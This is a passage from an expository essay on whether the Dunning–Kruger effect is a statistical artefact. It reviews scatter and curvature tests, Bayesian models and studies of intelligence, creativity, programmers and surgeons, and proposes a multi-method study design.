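Hiller's conversion has unequal steps, which could change the result. Moving from box 13 to box 14 adds 1.5 IQ points, while moving from box 24 to box 25 adds 7.5. Nearly everyone in the study marked a box in the upper half, where the steps get larger, and high scorers marked slightly higher boxes than low scorers, so the conversion should stretch the high scorers' ratings most. That would widen the scatter at the top, which is evidence against a Dunning–Kruger effect, but also bend the line upwards, which is evidence for one.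 In *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023), Gignac and Zajenkowski reran both tests with this conversion and again reported no evidence for the effect.

Hiller's worry about unequal steps also applies to a 2022 study in which Gignac asked people to rate their financial knowledge from 1 to 7 and again found a straight line. If the step from 1 to 2 means something different to people than the step from 6 to 7, we can learn little from a straight line on that scale.

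### What the scatter test measures

The scatter test has a more serious problem. Kruger and Dunning claimed that low scorers guess too high, not that they guess erratically. Suppose three people each get 6 out of 20, and the line fitted to the whole class gives an average guess of 12 at that score.

| Person | Score | Guess | Overestimate | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nia | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
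| Omar | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Pat | 6 | 18 | 12 | 6 |

Nia knows exactly how she did, but on the Glejser test her guess counts as badly wrong, just like Pat's. Omar's counts as perfect, although he guessed twice his actual score. If everyone who scored 6 guessed 12, the low scorers' guesses would have no scatter, even though none of them had noticed how badly they had done. This could easily happen if they all used the same wrong method and were equally confident in it.

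Uniform scatter is therefore weak evidence against the dual-burden account, and wide scatter at the bottom is weak evidence for it, since some of that scatter may come from people like Nia. Gignac has since argued that this test is less direct than testing for curvature, because it doesn't separate overestimation from underestimation. Adamecz and colleagues ran it on their data from British children and found uneven scatter, but chose not to rely on the result.

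Curvature is closer to what Kruger and Dunning had in mind. If the line is flat among low scorers, people who did very badly guess about the same score as people who did only fairly badly. But the slope depends on how people use the scale as well as on what they know. Magnus and Peresetsky point out that the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the spread of the guesses and divided by the spread of the scores. Suppose people know their scores exactly but report a number halfway between their score and 50. Their guesses correlate perfectly with their scores, yet the slope is 0.5. If only low scorers hedged like this, the line would bend even though they knew their scores as well as everyone else did.

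### Bends from the ends of the scale

The ends of the scale can bend the line too. In Magnus and Peresetsky's model of the Moscow exam, students' random errors are equally large for everyone. In the simplest version, a prediction that would fall below 0 becomes 0, and one that would go above 100 becomes 100. (Real students hardly ever predict 0 or 100, so the fuller version replaces these with random values, most of them near the ends.)

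Here are the average predictions from the simple version if the typical error is 30 marks, about the size that Magnus and Peresetsky needed for their closest fit:

| True grade | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 12 | 24 | 41 | 59 | 76 | 88 |

The predictions rise by 12 marks over the first 20 grade marks, by 17 over the next 20 and by 18 over the 20 after that. The curve then flattens again, so it bends at both ends even though insight does not differ.

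The result of a curvature test on such data depends on where the students fall on the curve. The average grade in Moscow was 39.8, and only 14 percent of the grades were above 60. Most of these students were on the lower part of the curve, where it gets steeper, so the test could indicate poorer insight among weak students even in a model where all students are equally uncertain. On an easy exam, most students would be on the upper part, where the curve flattens, and the same test could miss a real effect. How much this matters depends on the size of the errors. With a typical error of 13 marks, which is more believable for these students, nearly all of the lower bend is below a grade of 20.

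The ends of the scale also affect scatter, which may partly explain why professors' errors clustered more tightly than novices' in Nuhfer's science literacy data.

### Intelligence and creativity

*Less-Intelligent and Unaware* (Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues, 2022) applied both tests to several kinds of intelligence. The 281 participants, mostly university students, took 20-question tests of verbal, numerical and spatial intelligence, and the researchers averaged the three results to measure general intelligence. Before taking these tests, the participants saw a graph of how IQ is distributed in the population and rated themselves in IQ points, on a scale from 55 to 145, which avoids Hiller's problem.

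| Kind of intelligence | Pattern on the usual plot | Scatter (Glejser correlation) | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | yes | −0.06 | none found |
| Verbal | yes | −0.17 | some, but not robust |
| Numerical | no | +0.04 | gone without one participant |
| Spatial | yes | +0.03 | none found |

Only the scatter for verbal intelligence was reliably different from zero. A curve fit the verbal data significantly better than a straight line, but when Hofer and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data, the plausible values for the bend included zero. They suggest that people may find it harder to be honest with themselves about verbal intelligence because they value it more. The verbal test was also the least reliable of the three, with an internal consistency of .65 against .78 and .86.

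*No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* covers two studies, with 425 and 317 people. Participants thought of creative uses for everyday objects such as a brick or a car tyre, and judges rated their ideas. Participants also assessed themselves before and after the task, both in general terms and in comparison with others, giving eight sets of self-estimates across the two studies.

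The usual plot showed the pattern all eight times. The bottom quarter overestimated itself by 24 to 38 percentile points, and the top quarter underestimated itself by 30 to 38. The Glejser correlations were all negative, from −0.05 to −0.13, and four were reliably so. The curvature test gave a significant result only once, in the first study, when people compared themselves with others before the task. Including that bend explained an additional one percent of the variation in self-estimates, and it didn't reappear in the second study.

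The researchers conclude that there is no strong support for the effect, which is fair. But these studies were too small to rule it out. The eight Glejser correlations average about −0.10, and the researchers calculate that a study needs more than 780 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of that size. A bend that explains one percent more of the variation needs nearly as many. (It is also less impressive than it sounds that all eight correlations were negative, because each study got four of them from the same people.)

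Hofer's sample had another weakness. Its average general IQ was 109, so it contained few of the low performers the claim is about.

### The Cornell questions again

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, used much larger samples. They had estimated from pilot studies that even with 4,000 people they would find the effect only 82 to 85 percent of the time. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them grammar and logic questions as close as possible to the original Cornell questions. After they excluded people who had misunderstood the instructions or rushed, 3,515 remained for grammar and 3,543 for logic. Each test had 20 questions with five options, and people guessed afterwards how many they had got right.

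Jansen and colleagues then built a model of how a reasonable person would arrive at such a guess. The person starts with a belief about their own ability. After each question, they believe that they got it right or that they got it wrong, and they are mistaken about this with probability ε (the Greek letter epsilon):

P(believes right) = (1 − ε) × P(right) + ε × P(wrong)

The chance of a right answer depends on the person's ability and the difficulty of the question, with an allowance for lucky guesses. The person also judges whether each answer was right, and ε is the chance that this judgment is wrong. If ε is 0, people always know whether they were right. If it is 0.5, their judgments are no more accurate than a coin toss. After the test, the person combines these judgments with their starting belief by Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a belief on evidence, and turns the result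 into an expected score.

Even when ε is 0, low scorers in this model overestimate themselves and high scorers underestimate themselves slightly, because the starting belief pulls everyone's self-assessment toward the same value. A more optimistic starting belief raises the whole line, and a larger ε flattens it.

The researchers compared two versions. In the equal-insight version, ε is the same for everyone. In the poorer-insight version, it falls as the score rises:

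ε = ε₀ − α × (questions right / 20)

| | Grammar | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| Average guess | 12.5 | 10.9 |
| ε if the same for everyone | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| ε if it varies, from a score of 0 to a score of 20 | 0.45 to 0.35 | 0.50 to 0.35 |
| Fall in squared error when ε varies | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Advantage of varying ε on the BIC | 29 | 49 |

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) measures how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. Statisticians usually treat a BIC difference of more than 10 as very strong evidence, so both studies strongly supported the poorer-insight model. A simple test for curvature also favoured a curve over a straight line in each. In The Psychologist, Dunning cites this work as evidence that the effect is more than a statistical artefact.

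The improvement was tiny. Going by the published spread of the guesses, the equal-insight version explains about 8 percent of the variation in people's grammar guesses, and the poorer-insight version about 9 percent. For logic, the figures are about 4 and 5.5 percent. With thousands of people, even a difference this small is easy to distinguish from chance. But when Jansen and colleagues grouped people into quarters, as Kruger and Dunning had done, they could no longer see a clear difference between the two versions, so more than twenty years of argument over data grouped this way was unlikely to settle the question.

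Participants in these studies didn't say which of their answers they thought were right, so the researchers inferred ε from the shape of the curve that links guesses to scores. Anything that flattens the bottom of the curve will therefore look like a larger ε among low scorers. The researchers acknowledge that changing how firmly people hold their starting belief has a similar effect. Low scorers might notice their mistakes as often as other people do but change their minds less. An ε of 0.40 or 0.45 would also mean that people judge their own answers almost at random, which I doubt. It seems likelier that ε reflects other things that keep people's guesses close together.

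Taken at face value, the result supports only the weak version of the dual-burden account, because it doesn't show that low scorers make poorer use of what they know.

### How big the bend is

Gignac (2024), in *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, measured the bend in two samples of about 3,500 people each who had taken grammar and logical reasoning tests. These appear to be Jansen's data, judging by the sample sizes and test topics. Gignac fitted a straight line and then a flexible curve that follows the local average of the guesses, and counted any height of the curve above the line at the lowest scores as the Dunning–Kruger effect. It came to 7 to 9 percentile points at most, and only among about 0.2 percent of the participants, roughly seven people in each sample, who had all scored no better than chance.

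Jansen reports strong evidence for the effect and Gignac calls it negligible, but the two results are compatible because a bend can be real and small. Gignac's method also makes almost any such effect look rare. In a simulation with a Dunning–Kruger effect built in, the method gave 20 points of extra overestimation at an IQ of 55, which applies to 0.14 percent of people, and only 7 points at an IQ of 70.

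The curve that Adamecz and colleagues fitted to British children shows why. In standard units, their two equations are

straight line: self-rating = 0.50 × ability
curve: self-rating = −0.12 + 0.55 × ability + 0.12 × ability²

The curve is much steeper for able children than for less able ones. Yet at one standard deviation below average, it is slightly below the straight line, so Gignac's method would count no extra overestimation there. At two standard deviations below average, where there are few people, the curve is only a quarter of a standard deviation above the line. The straight line already includes most of the low scorers' overestimation because it is fitted to their data too.

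Adamecz and colleagues measure the effect by how much better the curve fits than the line. The curve explains 27.6 percent of the variation in self-ratings and the line 25.0 percent. They divide the difference by 25 to get a 10 percent improvement, and compare that with the range of 2 to 4 percent that Gignac and Zajenkowski had proposed as the smallest effect that matters. If that range refers to the extra variation explained, as such figures usually do, the comparable figure is the difference itself, 2.6 percentage points, which is just inside the range. Jansen's bends, at 1 to 1.5 points, would fall below it, as would the bend that Dunkel, Nedelec and van der Linden found in an American survey in 2023, which Adamecz and colleagues put at 1.1 points.

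### Luck at the bottom of the scale

These tests compare the self-estimate itself with the score, so subtraction can't produce a slope as it can in the shared-axis plot. But Gignac and Zajenkowski, Hofer, Jansen and the creativity researchers all used the same test result to measure skill and to look for poorer insight, so luck in that result still flattens the line. If luck makes up the same share of the variation at every level, the line stays roughly straight and the curvature test mainly loses power, but the line bends if luck matters more at the bottom.

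Someone who guesses on all 20 of Jansen's multiple-choice questions will get 4 right on average, and about five in six such people will get between 2 and 6. They can't know whether they got 2 or 6. If they all knew they were guessing, they would all predict 4, and the line of self-assessment against score would be flat across that range. A curvature test could count this as poor insight, although nobody could have predicted their score better. Jansen's model lets people allow for lucky guesses when they judge their ability, but it still ties ε to the score.

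Gignac estimates that reliability falls to about 0.40 at the extremes of the distribution. Suppose self-estimates rise by 0.5 of a point for each point of skill at every level, and people don't know how much luck affected their scores. The line will then have a slope of 0.40 where reliability is 0.80, and 0.20 where reliability is 0.40. The drop in reliability alone makes the line half as steep among low scorers. It should also flatten the line among high scorers, so it explains a flat start better than it explains a line that keeps getting steeper.

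The British data are the least open to this objection, because each child's ability came from up to 18 tests. Adamecz and colleagues still found a bend when they left out the lowest and highest 5 percent of children, and then the lowest and highest 10 percent, so it doesn't depend only on a few extreme scores. The bend could still come partly from the limits of the self-rating scale, since children above the bottom tenth for ability can also give the lowest answer to all seven questions.

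## The measurements a decisive study would need

No study so far has ruled out every rival explanation. The Maastricht study removed luck from its measure of skill but asked each student for only one self-estimate. The Edinburgh puzzle study collected a confidence rating for every answer but measured skill with more puzzles of the same kind. To settle the dispute, researchers would need two parallel tests, a measure of skill that doesn't come from a test, two self-estimates from each person and a confidence rating for each answer.

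### Why a second test is not enough

A second test with different questions removes luck, but not anything that affects both tests. In the Edinburgh study, McIntosh and colleagues used the same puzzle format throughout, including a countdown for the last five seconds. Someone who stays calm during a countdown would do better on both sets of puzzles than an equally good reasoner who panics.

Suppose three independent factors affect people's scores: skill (variance 40), familiarity with the question format (variance 20) and luck (variance 40). People's self-estimates match their skill except for random noise, so unskilled people are no more overconfident than skilled ones and the true slope is 0.

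first test = skill + format + luck on first test
second test = skill + format + luck on second test
self-estimate = skill + noise
gap = self-estimate − first test = noise − format − luck on first test

A general bias would add the same amount to every self-estimate, which wouldn't change any of the covariances. Now add an external criterion, a measure of competence that uses another method than the test. Here it is a mark for each person's work from judges who know neither the test scores nor the self-estimates:

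judged work = skill + judges' errors

The slope is the covariance of the gap with the measure of skill, divided by the covariance of the first test with that measure.

| Measure of skill | Covariance with the gap | Covariance with the first test | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | −20 − 40 = −60 | 40 + 20 + 40 = 100 | −0.60 |
| Second test, as an instrument | −20 | 40 + 20 = 60 | −0.33 |
| Judged work, as an instrument | 0 | 40 | 0 |

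The second test removes the effect of luck, but people who know the format well still score higher on both tests and so have a lower gap. Judged work contains no test questions, so familiarity with them can't affect it.

The test scores would not reveal the problem. The two tests correlate at 0.60, which a researcher would normally report as their reliability. Averaging a hundred such tests would bring the slope to about −0.33, and adding more would barely change it. The same mistake also exaggerates a real effect. If the true slope were −0.5, using the second test would give −0.67, while using the judged work would give −0.50.

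Feld and colleagues require that influences on the second measure other than skill be unrelated to those on the first. Familiarity with the test format doesn't violate this requirement, because they define skill broadly enough to include it. By that definition −0.33 is correct, since people who know the format really are better at the test than they think, but it is the wrong answer to whether bad programmers or bad doctors overrate themselves.

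### One skill, several methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, explain why a second test of the same kind can mislead. They describe every test as a combination of a trait and a method, either of which can make people's scores differ. Reliability is the agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, while validity is the agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. Agreement between two parallel tests is therefore evidence of reliability rather than validity, even when researchers use one of the tests as a separate measure of skill.

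One of their examples is a 1937 study in which the experimenter measured rats' hunger and thirst by how much they ran in an activity wheel, and again with an obstruction box. In the wheel, hunger and thirst correlated at .87, about as strongly as each measure correlated with itself on a retest (.83 and .92). Hunger measured in the wheel correlated with hunger measured in the box at only .48. The wheel scores were highly repeatable, but they seem to have depended more on how much a rat tends to run than on how hungry or thirsty it was.

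Campbell and Fiske ask for at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. Two measures of the same trait should agree with each other better than with measures of a different trait. In a study of programmers, scores on a test of fixing faults and judges' ratings of repairs should correlate more strongly with each other than with measures of another skill. That other skill should be closely related. Campbell and Fiske note that social poise is probably easy to distinguish from aesthetic interests, but that a researcher should also distinguish it from leadership.

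Their original rules compare raw correlations, which luck can lower. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) measure each trait with several items, correct the correlations for measurement error, and test whether the same-trait correlations are reliably higher. They demonstrate the method on 18,047 students.

The methods also have to be independent. Campbell and Fiske describe a study in which clinical psychologists rated themselves, and staff and teammates rated them. For assertiveness, the staff's ratings correlated at .71 with the teammates' but only .48 with the self-ratings. Staff and teammates may have agreed partly because the staff could see the teammates' ratings when they made their own. Judges who know a person's test score or self-estimate would cause the same problem in a study of overconfidence.

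### Two self-estimates and confidence in each answer

A single guess reflects a person's lasting belief about their skill, but also their mood that day and how they read the question. If people guess twice, on different days, only the lasting part should carry over. Suppose the guesses have a variance of 50 on each day and a covariance of 30. Then lasting belief accounts for 30 of the variance and noise for the other 20. If a single guess correlates with skill at 0.45, lasting belief correlates with skill at about 0.58.

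A second self-estimate therefore rules out erratic answering as the only reason guesses follow skill weakly. It would also help us interpret scatter. Nia and Pat, who both scored 6 but guessed 6 and 18, would look equally erratic on the Glejser test. If they gave the same guesses a week later, we would know they hold different but steady beliefs.

People may remember their first guess, so the second should use a different format. But a change of format can itself alter people's ratings. In *Towards a Theory of Software Development Expertise* (2018), software developers rated their Java expertise on a plain scale, and again at the end of the survey on a scale that gave more context. One sample, of experienced developers, rated themselves slightly higher the second time, while ratings in another sample hardly changed. If a new wording raises only the experts' ratings, self-estimates rise more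 steeply with skill, and the Dunning–Kruger pattern shrinks without anyone gaining insight into their own ability.

A second self-estimate can't reveal sensible hedging, because a person who is unsure and guesses near the middle will probably do so both times. Asking people how confident they are in each answer is more useful here. It tests whether low performers noticed their mistakes but still gave themselves a respectable overall mark, as the hospital visitors may have done. The ratings should be percentages, so that researchers can compare them with how often the answers are right.

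Low performers' confidence ratings should be less informative in any case, but researchers can allow for this by adding a set of questions whose difficulty adjusts until everyone gets about three-quarters right. If low performers' confidence is still a worse guide to which of their answers are right, their lower scores can't be the reason.

### What each position predicts

Here is what the three positions predict once researchers have measured skill with judged work.

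| Position | Slope of overconfidence against skill | Scatter of self-estimates | Confidence in each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shared axis creates the pattern | about 0 | no prediction | no prediction |
| Regression plus a general bias | negative, and equally steep at every level of skill | equal at every level, except near the ends of the scale | equal metacognitive efficiency at every level |
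| Dual-burden account | negative, and steepest among the least skilled | wide if the least skilled guess at random, narrow if they share a wrong rule | lower efficiency among the least skilled, or high confidence in answers that follow a wrong rule |

A slope of 0 would mean that self-estimates rise point for point with skill, so that domain would have no Dunning–Kruger pattern to explain. A negative slope would refute the view that the shared axis alone produces the pattern, but it wouldn't help us choose between the other two positions. Scatter wouldn't help much either, since the dual-burden account fits almost any result.

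A study would have to use the shape of the line and the confidence ratings to decide between regression and the dual-burden account. If the line bends but efficiency is equal, only the weak version of the dual-burden account remains possible.

Even if unskilled people showed lower efficiency, that wouldn't prove that poor insight causes them to overestimate themselves. To test this, a study would need to compare unskilled people whose work the judges rated about equally. If poor insight is the cause, those whose confidence better separates their right answers from their wrong ones should overestimate themselves less. Because unskilled people mostly guess too high, this comparison avoids the problem with the Edinburgh path model.

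### A design for programmers

Programming suits such a study because researchers can keep the work, remove the names and send it to any number of judges. They could start with the 19 Java tasks that Bergersen, Sjøberg and Dybå used to build a test of programming skill. In that study, 65 professional developers in eight countries spent two days solving the tasks.

The study could recruit people ranging from first-year students to senior developers and measure how well they find and fix faults in code. On the first day, participants estimate how many of 40 short questions they would get right. They also estimate the mark out of 10 that experienced reviewers would give one of their repairs. Each mark has a description, such as "works, but a colleague would have to rewrite it". A week later, participants make both estimates again.

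Participants then take two 40-question tests on separate days and rate their confidence in each answer. On each of two other days, they repair a different faulty program at their normal pace, with their own tools. A different panel of three reviewers marks the repairs to each program, seeing only the code. To check that the tests and marks measure skill at fixing faults, participants also take a short test on explaining code and write an explanation for reviewers to mark.

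The researchers can use each method to check the other. They calculate the gap on a test using the reviewers' marks as the instrument, then the gap between the mark a person expected and the mark for the first repair using the tests as the instrument. Because familiarity with test questions affects only the tests and the reviewers' taste in code affects only the marks, a similar slope in both calculations is unlikely to be an artifact of either method.

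Estimating the slope doesn't require an enormous sample. In the worked example, if the noise in self-estimates has a variance of 20 and half the variation in marks reflects skill, 400 people would give a standard error of about 0.1, small enough to tell a slope of −0.5 from 0. The bend is much harder to detect, and Jansen and colleagues needed about 3,500 people per test to find one. A study of 4,000 programmers, with two repairs each and three reviewers per repair, would require 24,000 marks. A study of 1,000 people would be more realistic, but it could rule out only larger bends.

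### The studies that come nearest

The closest existing study of programmers is *Relations between effort estimates, skill indicators, and measured programming skill* (Jørgensen, Bergersen and Liestøl, 2019). In it, 104 professional Java developers from companies in Poland and Ukraine rated their own skill, then estimated how long they would need for four large projects and five small tasks. They completed only the small tasks, and an engineer who couldn't see their estimates or backgrounds generated the skill scores. When the researchers compared skill with the estimate for a small task, they left that task out of the skill score so that luck on it couldn't affect both.

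| Measured skill | Typical estimate, large projects | Typical estimate, small tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 43 hours | 278 minutes |
| Second quarter | 95 hours | 143 minutes |
| Third quarter | 107 hours | 128 minutes |
| Highest quarter | 66 hours | 112 minutes |

The least skilled developers gave the lowest estimates for the large projects, which Jørgensen and colleagues interpret as consistent with the Dunning–Kruger effect. But they gave the highest estimates for the small tasks. Nearly everyone solved one of these, which was to add a function to a coffee machine's program. The least skilled quarter were the most pessimistic about it, typically overestimating the time they needed by 464 minutes, compared with 48 minutes for the most skilled quarter.

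A general tendency of unskilled people to overrate themselves can't explain both results. The ratio between the two columns suggests that everyone's estimates were too close together, and that those of the least skilled were the closest. The highest quarter thought a large project would take about 35 times as long as a small task, while the lowest quarter thought it would take only about 9 times as long. The real ratio was probably in the hundreds, since correct solutions to the small tasks typically took 8 to 39 minutes, and other companies had spent around 100 hours or more on the two large projects with known times. If all developers were equally uncertain and shared the same bias, the four ratios should be similar.

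This is some evidence for poorer insight among the least skilled, though they were judging the size of a task rather than their own ability. Careless participants could also have produced this result by rushing both the estimates and the test. Nobody completed the large projects, so we don't know how long these developers would have taken. The skill scores came from five tasks of one kind, usually in a single session, so there may be a shared component like the one in the worked example.

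Surgeons have done better at collecting work scored by judges. In *Description of the Dunning-Kruger effect in general surgery residents during laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Porto, Frati and colleagues, 2024), 40 first-year residents each removed a pig's gallbladder by keyhole surgery and rated their own performance from 0 to 10. Two experienced surgeons then scored the videos without knowing who was operating. The ten residents with the lowest scores averaged 3.8 and rated themselves 5.1 on average, while the ten with the highest scores averaged 8.1 and rated themselves 6.1.

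These scores come from judges instead of a test, but Porto and colleagues used them both to sort the residents and to calculate the gap. The slope between the two end groups, about −0.77, therefore has the same problem as the Cornell plots. The team could have reduced this problem with the data they had, by sorting the residents on one surgeon's scores and calculating the gap from the other's. Removing luck in the operation itself, such as an easy animal, would have required each resident to operate twice.

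### How such a study could fail

Judges may give higher marks to people who seem confident. In the pig study, the two surgeons could hear the residents talking to their supervisor, because part of the score depended on how much help the residents needed. If, in the worked example, each point of overconfidence raises a judge's mark by half a point and overconfidence has a variance of 20, the covariance between gap and mark is +10 instead of 0, and the slope is 10/40, or +0.25. This bias would cancel a real Dunning–Kruger effect of about −0.25. Researchers can detect the bias by giving some judges the work alone and others the work with a recording of the person discussing it. If the second set of marks follows the self-estimates more closely, confidence has influenced the judges.

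The criterion may also measure a different skill. Varban, Greenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery*, studied 20 surgeons whose peers had rated videos of them performing a gastric bypass, a weight-loss operation. The ratings didn't predict complications after another weight-loss operation, the sleeve gastrectomy, where the complication rate was 5.7 percent for the top-rated surgeons and 5.5 percent for the bottom-rated ones. Sleeve complications would therefore have been a poor measure of these surgeons' skill at bypasses.

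Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Impact of Surgeon Self-Awareness by Comparing Self vs Peer Ratings*, later compared surgeons who rated their own sleeve gastrectomy well above their peers' ratings with surgeons who rated it slightly below. The two groups had similar complication rates after that operation, but the overraters' patients had more leaks after a different operation, gastric bypass (0.65 against 0.27 percent). With six surgeons in each group, this difference could be due to chance.

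Campbell and Fiske suggest that when two measures of a skill disagree, both may be bad, one may measure something else, or there may be no single skill to measure. Testing the second skill, explaining code, helps to distinguish these possibilities. If reviewers' scores for repairs correlate with the test of explaining code as strongly as with the test of fixing faults, the reviewers may be marking how clearly people write.

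A criterion that correlates only weakly with the test makes a weak instrument. In the study of Java developers, the companies had graded their staff as junior, intermediate or senior, but these grades correlated with measured skill at only .14, and 26 percent of the senior developers were in the lowest quarter. Economists check an instrument with an F-statistic, which shows how well it predicts the first measure of skill, and they usually want a value above 10. The F-statistic was 31.6 for the first-year grades in Maastricht but would have been about 2 for the companies' grades, so the slope estimated from them could have taken almost any value.

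Scores at either end of the scale cause trouble because luck can move them in only one direction. Feld and colleagues collected predictions in a second course but left that course out of their analysis because too many students had the highest grade. Counting the scores at each end reveals this problem, and a pilot study can prevent it. Among the five small Java tasks, developers solved the coffee machine 96 percent of the time and the hardest task 15 percent of the time, so neither would distinguish people well on its own.

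Finally, people may be judging something other than what the criterion measures. Aebischer, Mantokoudis and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Soft‐Surgery in Cochlear Implantation*, asked 30 specialist surgeons to insert a hearing implant into two artificial ears and rate from 1 to 10 how gently they had done it. Sensors recorded the force, the pressure and the movement of the implant. The surgeons' ratings had almost no correlation with the combined sensor score (−0.08), and they couldn't tell which of their two insertions had gone better.

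On a shared-axis plot, these surgeons would show a strong Dunning–Kruger pattern. But Aebischer and colleagues point out that the peaks in force are often too small for a human hand to feel, and that the movements that cause pressure changes are too small to notice during surgery. The surgeons may have judged correctly how smooth the insertion felt. Asking people to compare two pieces of their own work is a good check for this problem, because a general bias raises both ratings equally. If even the most skilled people can't pick their better piece, the criterion probably measures something nobody could have judged.
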